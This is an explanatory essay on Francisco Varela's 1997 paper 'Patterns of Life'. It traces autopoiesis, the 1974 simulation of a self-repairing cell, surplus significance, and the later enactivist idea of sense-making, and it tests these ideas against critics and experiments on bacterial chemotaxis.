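# Francisco Varela's "Patterns of Life" (1997): identity, surplus significance and sense-making

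## The 1997 paper and the idea of a self-producing cell

In *Patterns of Life* (1997), published in the journal *Brain and Cognition*, the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela argued that a living thing, by continually producing itself, also produces a point of view from which its surroundings matter. He meant this to apply to a bacterium as much as to an animal with a brain. The argument became a starting point for enactivism, a school begun by Varela and colleagues that treats cognition as an organism's activity of bringing forth a meaningful world. Varela based the argument on an account of the living cell that he had been developing since the early 1970s.

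Varela (1946–2001) began that work in Santiago with the biologist Humberto Maturana. In *The Emergent Self* (2001), a self-portrait, he dated their central idea, autopoiesis (self-production), to 1970. By 1986 he had moved to Paris, where he became a director of research at the French national research centre, the CNRS, and worked on the nervous system, the immune system and theory. In a comment included in *The Emergent Self*, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman called Varela "amazingly inventive" but said that a molecular biologist would find the work "airy-fairy, flaky stuff".

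"Patterns of Life" began as a keynote address at the second European Conference on Artificial Life, held in Brussels in 1993. According to the note on its first page, some of its ideas had already appeared in Varela's 1991 essay "Organism: A meshwork of selfless selves". The argument therefore predates its publication by several years and addresses the artificial life research of the early 1990s.

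### Artificial life and the neglect of autonomy

Artificial life researchers try to understand living systems by synthesizing lifelike behaviour "in software, hardware and biochemicals", as Bedau puts it in *Artificial life*. The field took shape in the mid-1980s. Varela saw two motives behind it. One was practical, with hoped-for uses in robotics and nanotechnology. The other, which interested him more, was that theories of life could also be tested by construction, whereas physicists had tested their theories mainly by prediction. For example, researchers could test a theory of what makes a cell a cell by trying to make one.

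Varela complained that people who studied life had forgotten its autonomy. He had made much the same complaint twenty years earlier. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) wrote in *Autopoiesis* that the successes of molecular biology, genetics and evolutionary theory had drawn attention to isolated components and led biologists to treat reproduction as a necessary feature of life. Hardly anyone then asked what makes an organism a single whole, whether or not it reproduces. Varela thought later modellers also had other aims. Many of them used cellular automata, grids whose squares change state according to the states of their neighbours. As he saw it, work on John Conway's Game of Life was about reproduction and Stephen Wolfram's was about patterns in space and time, and neither was about how a thing comes to mark itself off from its background.

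In the 1974 paper, a system is autonomous when the product of its operation is the system itself. A printing press is not autonomous, because it produces books and other machines produce the press. Neither is a ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins. Other ribosomes make some of its parts, but the processes that put it together are not its own. Varela and his co-authors called such systems allopoietic, "other-producing". In 2007 Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, in *Autonomy*, still found no agreement among artificial life researchers on what "autonomy" means.

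### Identity and operational closure

Varela's remedy in 1997 was to put two propositions at the centre of the subject. Proposition 1 reads: "Organisms are fundamentally a process of constitution of an identity." By identity he meant a coherence that a system gives itself through its own activity. He treated it as a process and ruled out any suggestion of personality or mind. A bacterium has an identity in this sense because it remains one thing while its molecules are replaced. Proposition 2 depends on the first because it makes this identity the point of reference for the organism's dealings with its surroundings.

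A cell's identity comes from operational closure, a term Varela carried over from *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979). A set of processes is operationally closed when the processes depend on one another in a circle, so that their main combined effect is to keep the network going. In the simplest case, A produces B and B produces A. Varela used "closure" in the mathematical sense of recursion, where the results of an operation feed back into it, and he dismissed as nonsense the idea that a living system is closed off from interaction. A cell can be closed in this sense while constantly taking in sugar and giving off waste, because closure describes only how its processes depend on one another.

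Varela concludes from this that the cell's coherence needs no central controller, since it arises from many local interactions. He also concludes that the cell's identity isn't located in any particular part of it, although the cell as a whole interacts with other things.

### What makes a cell a living unit

Autopoiesis is the form that operational closure takes in a cell. On Varela's definition, an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce and destroy components, and two conditions hold for those components:

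(i) they continuously regenerate and realize the network that produces them; and

(ii) they constitute the system as a distinguishable unit in the domain in which they exist.

In a living cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds the reacting molecules together. Without the membrane, the reactions would stop. McMullin (2000), in *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis*, roughly describes this as "collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation". Collective autocatalysis means that the molecules in a set speed up one another's production, so that the set makes more of itself. Spatial individuation means that the set also has a boundary, which it must make itself.

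Beer's *A Factory that Makes Itself* sorts most scientific definitions of life into those that list the materials organisms are made of and those that list typical characteristics, such as metabolism, growth and self-replication. Varela rejected both. He wanted a description general enough to cover life on another planet or life made by people, but specific enough that a biologist could find the pattern it described in a real bacterium. That pattern stays the same while matter flows through the cell. If a disturbance pushes the cell beyond its viable range, the network breaks down and the cell dies.

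Varela deliberately left reproduction out of the definition. Logically, a unit must exist before it can be reproduced, so an account of reproduction presupposes an account of the unit. A sterile animal is alive even though it cannot reproduce. But he wrote that identity has no "historical precedence" over reproduction, so he was not claiming that self-maintaining cells existed first and began to multiply later. Without reproduction, life could not have lasted in the turbulent conditions of the early Earth, and it could not have evolved, since evolution needs a succession of units.

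Self-production and reproduction are easier to separate in logic than in chemistry. Von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, points out that a cell can stay as it is only if it makes exactly as much boundary as it loses. It collapses if it makes less and must burst or divide if it makes more, so reproduction follows almost automatically from self-production. Chemists did achieve the balance in 2001, when they held membrane-bound droplets at a steady size by feeding them one compound that built the membrane and another that destroyed it.

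### The 1974 simulation

Varela, Maturana and Uribe had used a computer model to try to show that something simpler than a bacterium could meet the definition. "Patterns of Life" describes that model again.

The model is a flat grid. At the start, a few squares hold a catalyst and all the others hold units of substrate, the raw material. Everything moves at random. When two neighbouring units of substrate lie next to a catalyst, they may combine into one new element, which the 1974 paper calls a link and the 1997 paper a monomer. Varela calls this step composition. Because two units have become one, composition leaves an empty square that more substrate can drift into.

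Links that meet can bond. Each link can form at most two bonds, so the links form chains without branches, and the rules forbid bond angles sharper than 90 degrees. Once bonded, links stop moving. A chain may eventually bend round and close on itself with a catalyst inside, though this can depend on chance. In a run that *Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* (2024) traces step by step, the angle rule prevented one link from bonding with the link below it, and the ring closed only after that link had decayed.

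The closed chain works as a membrane because substrate can pass through it but the catalyst and loose links cannot. Links decay, bonded or not, each with the same small probability at every time step, so gaps keep opening in the membrane. Meanwhile, substrate diffuses in and the catalyst turns it into new links, which accumulate inside because they cannot get out. When a link in the membrane decays, there is a good chance that a loose link will drift into the gap and bond there. Repair can easily fall behind decay, because a ring needs roughly ten links to enclose any space, and a larger ring has more links that can fail, while the rate of repair stays limited. The probability of decay had to be below about 0.01 per step for any lasting structure to form.

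Varela valued the two-way dependence between parts and whole here. The local rules produce the ring, and the ring traps links near the catalyst, which allows the rules to maintain it. He thought this did much to dissolve the old dispute between mechanists, who explained organisms by their parts, and vitalists, who believed that life needed something more. The ring's shape alone does not make it an autopoietic unit. According to the 1974 paper, if every process were stopped while the ring was closed, the result would be a crystal.

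### What the published rules left out

In the 1990s Barry McMullin of Dublin City University set out to rebuild the model in modern software. McMullin (1997) found that the published algorithm did not match the published results. The mismatch was explained by unpublished FORTRAN IV code for an early version of the program, which Varela allowed McMullin to release. McMullin and Varela (1997) reported that the program had contained a rule the 1974 paper never mentioned, chain-based bond inhibition, and that the model does not work without it.

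The rule prevents two links from bonding if either lies next to a link that already has both its bonds. As von Kamp explains, this keeps the links inside the ring loose. Without the rule, they tend to bond to one another, and bonded links cannot move, so none are free to mend a gap.

For more than twenty years, anyone who programmed the rules as printed would have been missing one that was essential to the result. The discovery does not refute the model, because McMullin and Varela did obtain rings that formed spontaneously and persisted when they included the rule. The rule is also local, since it concerns only a link and its immediate neighbours, so Varela's point about the absence of a central controller still holds. His claim that such units arise "through these very simple rules" looks weaker, because one of the rules serves specifically to keep spare parts available, and his own description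 of the simulation in *Patterns of Life* also omits it.

Von Kamp, whose doctoral work McMullin supervised, went further and denied that the original rings are autopoietic at all. One objection is that an open membrane is not a boundary, so the ring that forms after a gap would be a new unit and not the old one repaired. Von Kamp admits that this is a very conservative reading, and few people would say that a punctured cell that reseals itself has been replaced by another. The catalyst raises a harder objection, because every link depends on it but nothing in the model produces it. It is there from the start and never decays. The 1974 paper makes an exception for permanent components of this kind, but the exception fits badly with condition (i), which requires the components to regenerate the network that makes them. The simulation shows a network that builds and mends its boundary but does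 not make all of its own working parts. Von Kamp's extended version, in which catalysts produce more catalysts, comes closer.

### Self-replicating micelles

A grid also has only the chemistry its programmers give it. In 1989 Varela and the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi proposed a real chemical candidate, the reverse micelle. This is a tiny droplet of water in an oily solvent, surrounded by a single layer of surfactant, a soap-like molecule with one end that mixes with water and one that does not. Bachmann, Schmidli and Luisi note that such structures, like living ones, assemble themselves and have a closed boundary that separates inside from outside and acts as a semipermeable membrane.

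Luisi's group made the idea work in the early 1990s. In one experiment that von Kamp describes, the water inside the droplets contained permanganate, which does not dissolve in the oily phase, and the oily phase contained octanol, which does not dissolve in water. The two could meet only at the surface of each droplet, where they reacted to form octanoate, which is itself a surfactant and joined the surface layer. Each droplet grew until it became unstable and split in two, and the process went on until the ingredients ran out.

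In these droplets, the boundary does create the conditions for its own production, through ordinary chemistry rather than a programmed bonding rule. But the network consists of a single reaction, and the experimenters supplied the permanganate, as they supplied the enzymes in a related experiment. The droplets meet condition (ii) of the definition well but condition (i) only weakly.

Suppose a chemist overcame this and made a droplet that produced all of its working parts. An observer could then say under what conditions it would last or burst. It would still be unclear whether either outcome mattered to the droplet, and why anything should matter to a system that makes itself.

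## How Varela derives a world of significance from identity

In Proposition 2, Varela wrote that an organism's identity gives "the point of reference for a domain of interactions". Sugar or acid acts on particular molecules in a cell, but it also affects whether the cell as a whole carries on or falls apart. Varela took this whole to be the source of the "informational, intentional, or semantic values" in every living thing. He concluded that organisms bring forth significance themselves rather than receiving it from outside.

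His argument runs through several pages of the paper. Set out in order, it has five steps:

1. An autopoietic system marks itself off from its surroundings. By producing itself as a unit, it also settles what lies outside it.
2. The system must stay coupled to those surroundings. A cell depends on them for its upkeep and would otherwise dissolve back into them.
3. The system has the active part in this coupling, because its self-production draws the line between inside and outside. In drawing that line, it creates a perspective.
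4. There are therefore two ways to describe the surroundings. The environment is the surroundings as an observer describes them, without reference to the organism. The world is the surroundings as they matter to the organism, given how it maintains itself.
5. The organism's perspective adds something to the physical encounter. Varela called this difference between environment and world the "surplus of signification", and elsewhere in the paper the "surplus of significance".

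Few biologists would dispute that cells both separate themselves from their surroundings and depend on them, and the distinction between environment and world is largely a matter of definition. The argument therefore depends on whether self-production creates a perspective. On a modest reading, Varela meant that once a self-maintaining thing exists, some encounters help it persist and others do not. On a stronger reading, he meant that the cell has its own point of view, and critics have replied that only the observer has one. His wording fits both readings. He wrote that one can understand the exterior only from the "inside", but he put that word in quotation marks and added "so to speak".

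Varela had held this view for some years before 1997. In *Structural coupling and the origin of meaning in a simple cellular automation*, Varela (1988) argued that a system's history of coupling with an environment establishes what is relevant to it and brings forth "a world of signification". The key passage of "Patterns of Life", on the surplus and on sugar as food, appears nearly word for word in Varela's 1991 essay on the organism. Weber and Varela (2002) quote the passage from that essay in *Life after Kant*.

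### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

Varela's main example is a bacterium in water that contains more sucrose in one direction than in another. The philosopher Evan Thompson describes its behaviour more fully in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience* (2012). The cell tumbles until it happens to face a direction in which it meets more sugar, then swims forward by rotating its flagella like a propeller. Receptors in its membrane detect the local sugar concentration, which affects how the cell moves, and this movement changes what it senses next.

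A biologist can describe all this without mentioning food. Varela lists the effects of sucrose on the permeability of the membrane, the viscosity of the liquid and the hydromechanics of the beating flagella. He accepts this description as physics and chemistry, but argues that countless other things are going on in the same water, and that biologists pick out the gradient and the flagella because of their part in feeding, which is an activity of the whole bacterium. He thinks biologists move so easily between this description and one in terms of feeding that they overlook what the organism's perspective has added.

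According to Varela, sucrose has significance as food only when a bacterium swims up a sucrose gradient and its metabolism uses the molecule in a way that sustains the cell's identity. Thompson likewise says that sucrose is a real part of the physical environment, but its status as food depends on its relation to the bacterium. A chemist who knew everything about the sucrose molecule but nothing about any organism could not work out that it was a nutrient.

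Without the bacterium, the sugar would still diffuse and the liquid would be just as viscous. An observer could still write down the laws that connect the two. But neither would have any special significance, because nothing in the water would depend on them to continue existing.

Varela adds that rocks and crystal beads do not single out sugar gradients as meaningful, because significance requires "an actively constituted identity". A bacterium lasts only while it keeps turning what it takes in into more of itself, so an encounter with sugar affects whether the bacterium continues to exist. A rock in the same water also interacts with the sugar, but taking part in a relation is not enough for significance, since sucrose is also in a relation with the water it dissolves in. Liability to damage is not enough either. Acid eats away limestone, but limestone does nothing to remain limestone.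 Varela thought self-production alone was enough to make this difference, but Thompson (2011), following Ezequiel Di Paolo, later denied this.

### Why the surplus is not free invention

The bacterium does not determine how sucrose behaves. Sucrose can serve as food only because it forms gradients and crosses cell membranes, and Varela insisted that an organism builds its world on such regularities, which allow it to stay coupled to its environment. A poison would kill bacteria that swam towards it, whatever their perspective. Varela sought a position between "rigid isolation", in which the organism would make up its own world, and "simple continuity" with physical chemistry, in which there would be no surplus significance.

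The word "surplus" also describes only half of the difference between environment and world. Weber and Varela point out that most of what happens around an organism never becomes relevant to it. The bacterium's world is richer than its environment because it contains food, but it also leaves out nearly everything else.

Varela knew that talk of meaning in bacteria could sound like vitalism, and he warned against "vaporous clouds". In his account, significance comes from how the cell is organized. Physical forces act at particular places on the cell, and those places belong to a network that works as a whole. He saw no need for a vital force to steer the cell from outside, or for a genetic program that contained the meaning in advance.

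### Lack and breakdown

Varela also described this process in terms of a "permanent lack" in the living. Physical surroundings have no relevance of their own, so the organism must keep supplying it for as long as it lives. The cell must treat some molecules as relevant and others as irrelevant, follow a gradient up rather than down, and let in more of one ion but not of another.

Varela wrote that relevance must come "ex nihilo", out of nothing. This seems to conflict with his claim that an organism builds its world on physical regularities, but the two are compatible if "nothing" means only the absence of relevance. Sugar is already present in a bacterium's environment, but its importance depends on the bacterium.

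The process starts with breakdowns, which are disturbances of self-production. A breakdown may be as small as a change in the concentration of a substance the cell uses, or as large as a tear in its membrane. Varela held that every breakdown starts an action on what is missing, so that the cell's identity can continue, though he denied that "so that" implied purpose. For example, the cell may move to a place with different nutrients or speed up the flow of a substance it needs to build something. On this account, sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium keeps using it up.

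Varela gave the membrane's self-repair in the 1974 simulation as an example. The example is weak because the loose links only drift at random, so a gap gives a link somewhere to bond but does not make it move there. A swimming bacterium fits the description much better because it changes its behavior when the sugar concentration changes. Varela used the phrase "action on what is missing" for both cases and so overlooked a difference that matters for deciding when a system has begun to act.

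### The two dimensions of cognition

Varela called this continual activity cognitive, and he expected readers to object to the word. In his usage, cognition has two dimensions. The coupling dimension is the link with the environment that lets the organism continue as an individual. The interpretative dimension is the surplus of significance that a physical interaction acquires from the organism's perspective. When a bacterium takes in sucrose, the uptake belongs to the coupling dimension and the molecule's significance as food to the interpretative one. Neither dimension requires a nervous system, and Varela did not say that the bacterium is aware of the sugar.

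He justified the word by appealing to intentionality, the way a thought is about something or a desire is for something. The concept comes from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, and cognitive scientists later adopted it. Varela argued that an organism's link with its world is the "very essence" of intentionality, and that he had made explicit how it arises in nature. He offered this as a hypothesis that could turn a philosophical notion into a principle for natural science. In a 1992 talk in Dublin, which Xabier Barandiaran translated into Spanish as *Autopoiesis y una Biología de la Intencionalidad* (2003), he called the surplus the mother of intentionality. He also said that the crisis of classical cognitive science had left the question of intentionality open, and that autopoiesis was a natural place to start on it.

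The hypothesis explains how a system can be directed at some things and not others without containing anything that interprets signals for it. But philosophers usually expect more of intentionality, since a thought can be mistaken and can be about something that does not exist. Varela's account leaves at least some room for mistakes. Suppose a bacterium swam up a gradient of a molecule it could not digest. By his formula the molecule would not be food, because the cell's metabolism could not use it, yet the cell would pursue it as if it were. This mismatch between what a cell pursues and what keeps it going could count as a rudimentary error, though "Patterns of Life" does not develop the idea. The account is much further from explaining thoughts about things that do not exist, because the bacterium responds only to molecules that reach its receptors.

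### The closed loop of movement and sensation

Varela argued that in animals with brains, cognition in the ordinary sense continues the same basic process. He observed that multicellular organisms that move about as part of their way of life have a nervous system. It links their sense organs and nerve endings to their muscles and glands through a network of interneurons, nerve cells that connect other nerve cells. When an animal turns its head, it changes what reaches its eyes, which affects how it moves next. Varela concluded that behaviour is to a large extent "the regulation of perception". He therefore thought the usual laboratory stimulus, which an experimenter presents regardless of what the animal is doing, was less useful for understanding how animals perceive outside the laboratory.

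This loop gives the nervous system an operational closure of its own. Varela defined it by two conditions that parallel those for the cell. The nervous system consists of subnetworks that depend on one another and produce coherent patterns of activity, and these patterns

(i) continuously maintain stable correlations between sensing and moving; and

(ii) give rise to the behaviour of the whole organism as a unit that moves through space.

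Varela called the resulting unit a cognitive self. Coherent behaviour marks it off, as a membrane marks off a cell. Neither needs a central controller. He contrasted this with the then-dominant computationalist view that a brain takes in information from outside and processes it in stages to build a central representation.

An animal must also value whatever it meets, by liking, disliking or ignoring it, and act accordingly, so surplus significance appears again at this level. Varela compared the nervous system to a jazz improviser, for whom the environment provides an "excuse" to make music. He added that without constant coupling to the environment, the nervous system would be a "solipsistic ghost".

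### Colour vision and virtual reality

To show how far such worlds can differ, Varela used the example of colour vision, the subject of *Ways of coloring* (Thompson, Palacios and Varela, 1992). A colour space is an arrangement of all the colours an animal can tell apart. It has as many dimensions as are needed to specify one of those colours, which is three for people with ordinary colour vision. Teleost fishes (the group that includes most living fish), birds, mammals and insects have evolved colour spaces that differ both in their number of dimensions and in what the colours mean for behaviour. These animals therefore differ in which colours they see, not just in how finely they distinguish them.

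The example of colour vision is good evidence that one physical environment can support several perceptual worlds, but weaker evidence that those worlds come from the animals' self-produced identities. A camera with four kinds of sensor could also sort light in four dimensions, even though nothing matters to a camera. Colour bears on Varela's argument when an animal uses it to stay alive, as when a bee finds a flower by its colour and feeds there.

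Varela also used the virtual reality of the early 1990s as an example. He wrote that although the images were poor, the sensors were insensitive and the program ran on a personal computer, after about fifteen minutes people felt they inhabited a body in the new world and were truly flying through walls. He cited no study for this. He inferred that the nervous system is so good at finding regularities that "any basic material suffices" for it to bring forth a compelling world.

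That claim is too strong. Virtual reality convinces people partly because the image changes when they move their heads, much as the view of a real room would. This supports Varela's claim that perception depends on a loop between movement and sensation, but it also shows that the material has to meet demanding conditions. Also, a virtual wall cannot hurt anyone, and virtual sugar cannot feed anyone. The virtual world is vivid but has little bearing on whether the user survives, whereas sugar was significant to the bacterium because its survival depended on it.

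### Whether the step from cell to brain is argued

When he moved from the single cell to the animal, Varela wrote that he would "expeditiously assume" the identity of a multicellular organism. He granted that this identity differs in kind from a cell's, but held that it also separates an autonomous entity from its environment.

The assumption hides a difficulty. By Proposition 2, each living cell in an animal's body has its own point of reference, and the interests of a cell and of the body can conflict, as they do when a tumour grows. Varela knew of the problem and quoted the biologist Leo Buss, who described development as a process that mediates potential conflicts between the cell and the individual. But Varela did not explain how that process gives the animal a single perspective.

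Five years later, Weber and Varela returned to the matter and denied that a multicellular organism is an autopoietic unit built out of smaller ones. They said that it inherits its autonomy through its "neural identity" and referred readers to earlier works for the full discussion. Their answer fits a dog but not an oak, which is multicellular and has no neurons. Either the oak has no world, although each of its cells has one, or multicellular identity has some source other than the nervous system.

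Varela argued that the closure of the nervous system resembles that of the cell. In *The Emergent Self*, he repeated the comparison, writing that the nervous system "operates in a similar way" to the cell. Thompson gives a better reason to connect them, arguing that the nervous system holds the body together as a single mobile agent and so contributes to the organism's identity. The bacterium also supports the connection, because it already links movement and sensation in a loop without neurons.

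Still, the likeness between the cell and the nervous system is incomplete where it is supposed to explain significance. A cell's network makes the components that keep it going, and the cell dies if the network fails. The loop of movement and sensation maintains a pattern of activity but does not make the neurons that carry the pattern. An animal needs sugar because of its metabolism, and the closure of its nervous system does not explain that need.

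## How surplus significance became sense-making

Varela's idea later became known as "sense-making", but he never used that word in the main text of "Patterns of Life". His closest term was "world-making", which he used for what an organism does when it responds to breakdowns. He adopted "sense-making" within a few years. Around the same time, he gave up the view, which he had held since his work with Maturana, that living things have no purposes.

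### The new word and the emails of 1999

Maturana wrote in 1970 that living is "a process of cognition", with or without a nervous system. Thompson (2004) reports in *Life and mind* that Varela later preferred to say that living is sense-making. The earliest use Thompson records is in an email of June 1999, in which Varela called it "silly" to treat the cognition of cells as just like that of animals. He thought the two had a common root in the basic capacity of a self-producing system to make sense of its surroundings.

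The emails were mainly about teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes. Maturana and Varela had called living systems "purposeless", and in 1997 Varela still insisted that a cell's response to a breakdown implied no teleology. Thompson had pointed out that this seemed inconsistent with Varela's commitment to phenomenology. Varela replied that he was "still quite suspicious" of purpose, an "elusive principle", and that sense-making was the more constructive idea. Thompson wasn't satisfied, because making sense of something sounds like a purposive activity. Six months later, in December 1999, Varela wrote that "in a funny way you do recover a full fledged teleology", one that was intrinsic to life and needed no outside source.

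Varela never explained the change in print, so the evidence for it is Thompson's account of an exchange in which he argued for one side. Thompson attributes the change to Varela's reading of Kant and phenomenology, and suggests that his terminal illness may also have played a part. The dates give little support to the illness explanation. Thompson (2007) recalls in *Mind in Life* that Varela learned in 1994 that he had hepatitis C, and five years later Varela was still resisting the idea of purpose.

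### Kant, Jonas and intrinsic teleology

*Life after Kant*, published after Varela's death, defends the new view. Weber and Varela began with Kant's distinction between two kinds of purposiveness. A river is useful to sailors only relative to what they want. An organism is purposive in itself, because each part exists through the others and for the sake of the whole. A tree's leaves feed its trunk, for example, and the trunk supplies its leaves. Kant called such a thing a natural purpose, "both cause and effect of itself". He held that human minds must judge organisms in this way, but that we cannot know whether purposes really exist in nature. He also doubted that anyone would ever explain even a blade of grass mechanically.

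Weber and Varela thought that biology had since supplied what Kant lacked. Autopoiesis describes in chemical terms how a cell can be both cause and effect of itself. This alone doesn't resolve Kant's doubt, because he had already granted that organisms are organized in a circle but doubted whether anyone could know that the circle has a purpose.

Weber and Varela turned to the philosopher Hans Jonas for that step. Jonas wrote that "life can only be known by life", and argued that we know purpose first from our own lives, in desire, effort and the wish to go on existing. Since we are organisms, purpose is real in at least one part of nature, not just something observers read into it. Weber and Varela wrote that when we see bacteria swim away from a harmful chemical, we can understand from our own case what they are doing.

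Jonas extended this to the simplest cells because an organism, unlike a stone, which keeps the same matter, stays the same only by replacing its matter. It therefore depends on supplies that may run out. Jonas concluded that even the simplest organism has a concern for its own existence. Weber and Varela accepted this and found two forms of intrinsic teleology in every cell. In their view, a cell's basic purpose is to maintain its identity, and this gives it a second purpose, to evaluate its surroundings in the light of the first. They called the second purpose "sense-creation".

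The appeal to experience works well against anyone who holds that purpose exists only in an observer's interpretation, because the observer's own purposes can't be explained that way. It is much weaker as an argument about bacteria, and Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward later criticized it as anthropomorphic. Metabolism shows that a bacterium, like a person, can die if it doesn't get what it needs, but not that the bacterium strives for anything.

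Thompson tried to reconcile Varela's two positions. The definition of autopoiesis includes no goals or functions, so Varela had been right to say that the organization itself contains no purpose. Thompson proposed that purpose appears only when an actual self-producing system interacts with an environment, and that it consists in the sense the system makes of that environment. This removes the contradiction, but the account of purpose now depends on what sense-making is.

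### Thompson's five steps and Boden's objection

Thompson expanded "living is sense-making" into five steps:

1. Life is autopoiesis, which is both necessary and sufficient for minimal life.
2. Autopoiesis brings about a self, in the form of a living body.
3. A self brings with it a world, the domain of interactions proper to that self.
4. The emergence of self and world is sense-making. The organism's world is the sense it makes of its environment, a place of attraction and repulsion.
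5. Sense-making is cognition, in the minimal sense of perceiving and acting in ways that keep the organism viable.

The first three steps restate Varela's two propositions. The fourth adds that the process is emotive as well as cognitive, since the organism approaches some things and avoids others. In Thompson's view, none of this requires consciousness. He thought being conscious of something involves being able to form intentions about it, and he saw no reason to think a single cell could do that.

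According to Thompson, Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, objected that the fifth step conflates cognition with adaptation. Bacteria are certainly adapted to their surroundings, but Boden preferred to use "cognition" in a stricter sense, so that self-production would not automatically imply it.

Thompson replied that, as the autopoietic school understands adaptation, every living thing is adapted simply because it has not disintegrated. On his account, cognition is the activity that keeps an organism adapted, and without sense-making there would be no living and no adaptation to conserve. This separates cognition from adaptation, but it doesn't show why the activity deserves to be called cognition, which was Boden's complaint. It also treats adaptation as something an organism either has or lacks, which causes trouble for the fourth step because a world of attraction and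 repulsion has to contain better and worse.

### Di Paolo's adaptivity

Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works on artificial life and cognitive science, focused on this problem in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* (2005). He agreed with Weber and Varela that organisms make sense of their surroundings, but denied that autopoiesis was enough to explain it. Self-production supplies only one norm, which is that the network must continue, and by that norm every encounter the system survives is equally good.

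That leaves Varela's minor breakdowns and permanent lack unexplained. If a cell keeps producing itself after the concentration of some substance changes, bare autopoiesis gives no reason to call the change a breakdown or to say that anything is missing. It also doesn't explain why a bacterium prefers more sugar to less when it could live on either amount.

Di Paolo's answer was adaptivity. A system is adaptive if it can, in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to the environment so that, when it comes close enough to the limits of its viability,

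(i) it distinguishes changes that take it towards a limit from changes that take it away, and acts on them accordingly; and

(ii) it thereby turns the first kind into the second, or at least brings them nearer to it, and so avoids crossing the limit.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a cell dies unless its energy stays above 10. Its energy starts at 40 and falls by 2 at each step, so it reaches the limit in 15 steps. A cell that merely endures does not change as its energy falls. At step 10, with 20 units left, it is producing itself just as it was at the start. It dies at step 15 unless a current happens to carry it into sugar first.

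A second cell starts in the same state but detects the fall. At step 5, with 30 units left, it begins to swim, which raises its losses to 3 units a step. It reaches sugar at step 9 with 18 units. The first cell still has 22, so judged by energy alone, the cell that is about to die would look better off. But the second cell now gains 2 units a step and is back at 30 by step 15. The early fall counts as a lack only for the second cell, because only that cell responds to it. An observer can calculate that the first cell is heading for trouble, but nothing in the cell registers this.

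Maturana and Varela had described autopoietic systems as homeostatic, but homeostasis in their sense doesn't include adaptivity. It keeps a system's organization constant, and that organization is either present or absent. The ring in the 1974 simulation, for example, has nothing that registers how close it is to failing, so by Di Paolo's standard it does not engage in sense-making.

Di Paolo used the same idea to define agency. A cell running out of energy might slow its internal reactions or swim somewhere else. Both responses can be adaptive, but Di Paolo reserved the word "agency" for cases like the second, in which the cell regulates its coupling with the environment.

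The correction changes Varela's theory substantially, because significance no longer follows from self-production alone. Thompson accepted it in 2011 and so gave up the first of the five steps, holding instead that something needs adaptivity as well as autopoiesis to be recognizably alive. In later enactivist literature, sense-making usually means the activity by which an organism relates to its surroundings as good, bad or indifferent for its own continuation, and adaptivity makes the differences of degree possible.

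### What attracts a bacterium

Experiments can test whether real bacteria detect their own condition, and the classic ones suggested that they don't. The biochemist Julius Adler began to study chemotaxis, movement guided by chemicals, in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in the early 1960s. *Julius Adler* (2025), a National Academy of Sciences memoir by his former student Gerald Hazelbauer, describes the early method. Adler put bacteria in the middle of a plate of soft agar containing substances they could eat. As they used up the supply around them, they created a gradient, which they followed outwards in an expanding ring. Because the bacteria made the gradient by feeding, the method could not separate attraction to a chemical from its use as food.

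In 1969, Adler separated bacteria's attraction to chemicals from their metabolism of them, partly by using mutants with defects in taking up or metabolizing the sugar galactose. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) lists his five findings. Some chemicals that the bacteria metabolized extensively did not attract them, and some that they could not metabolize did. Chemicals still attracted them when another usable food was present. Chemicals with similar structures competed as attractants, while unrelated ones did not, as expected if each group had its own receptor. Some mutants were no longer attracted to a substance that they could still metabolize. Adler concluded that metabolizing an attractant was neither necessary nor sufficient for chemotaxis.

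This complicates Varela's sucrose example, which relied on the bacterium both swimming towards the molecule and using it. Adler's bacteria swim towards some molecules they don't use, because those molecules fit a receptor. They also use some molecules that don't attract them.

Over many generations, natural selection can still tie attraction to food. *E. coli* is generally drawn most strongly to the substances it consumes first, according to *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*, a 2021 review. *Metabolic Value Chemoattractants Are Preferentially Recognized at Broad Ligand Range Chemoreceptor* reports tests of a receptor in the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* with 15 closely related benzoates, only one of which supported growth. The receptor bound that one at a concentration of about 7 micromolar, compared with an average of 63 for the others,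 so it was far more sensitive to the useful molecule. Yet the receptor's signal did not depend on whether the cell could take up or metabolize the molecule, and some molecules that did not support growth also attracted the bacteria.

The match is also imperfect. *Structural basis for ligand recognition by a Cache chemosensory domain* reports that the plant pathogen *Pseudomonas syringae* was attracted to four small organic acids in a way that only partly followed their value as nutrients. AZoLifeSciences' *How Microbes Use Opposing Signals To Catch Moving Nutrients* (2026) notes that bacteria may avoid compounds they could eat, and that *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* may move towards harmful ones. If all chemotaxis worked through receptors of this kind, sugar would have been evaluated as good mostly over the history of the species, and the individual cell would inherit that evaluation whether or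 not it was right.

### A simulated cell that responds to its own metabolism

Egbert and colleagues set out to show that behaviour could depend directly on metabolism. Each of their simulated bacteria contains a catalyst that turns an energy source and a raw material into more of itself. The catalyst decays, so the reaction dies away without supplies. The cells have no sensors. They either run in a straight line or tumble, which turns them at random. The more catalyst a cell contains, the more often it tumbles, so a well-fed cell tumbles on the spot while a starving one wanders until it finds food.

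The researchers spread 100 such cells evenly over a square 200 units wide and usually repeated each run ten times. The cells gathered around a source of food. When a second food was available everywhere, they stopped gathering because they were already well fed. In another experiment, there were two food sources in different corners, and halfway through the researchers added a substance that blocked the use of one of them. The cells left that corner but stayed at the other. They also moved away from a poison, although they had no receptor for it. In another experiment, one chemical attracted only cells that had earlier picked up an ingredient they needed to use it.

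In the blocking experiment, the food was still there but stopped attracting the cells once they could not use it. This is very close to what Varela meant by surplus significance. Egbert and colleagues similarly concluded that whether a compound is an attractant depends on the cell's metabolism and history as well as on the compound.

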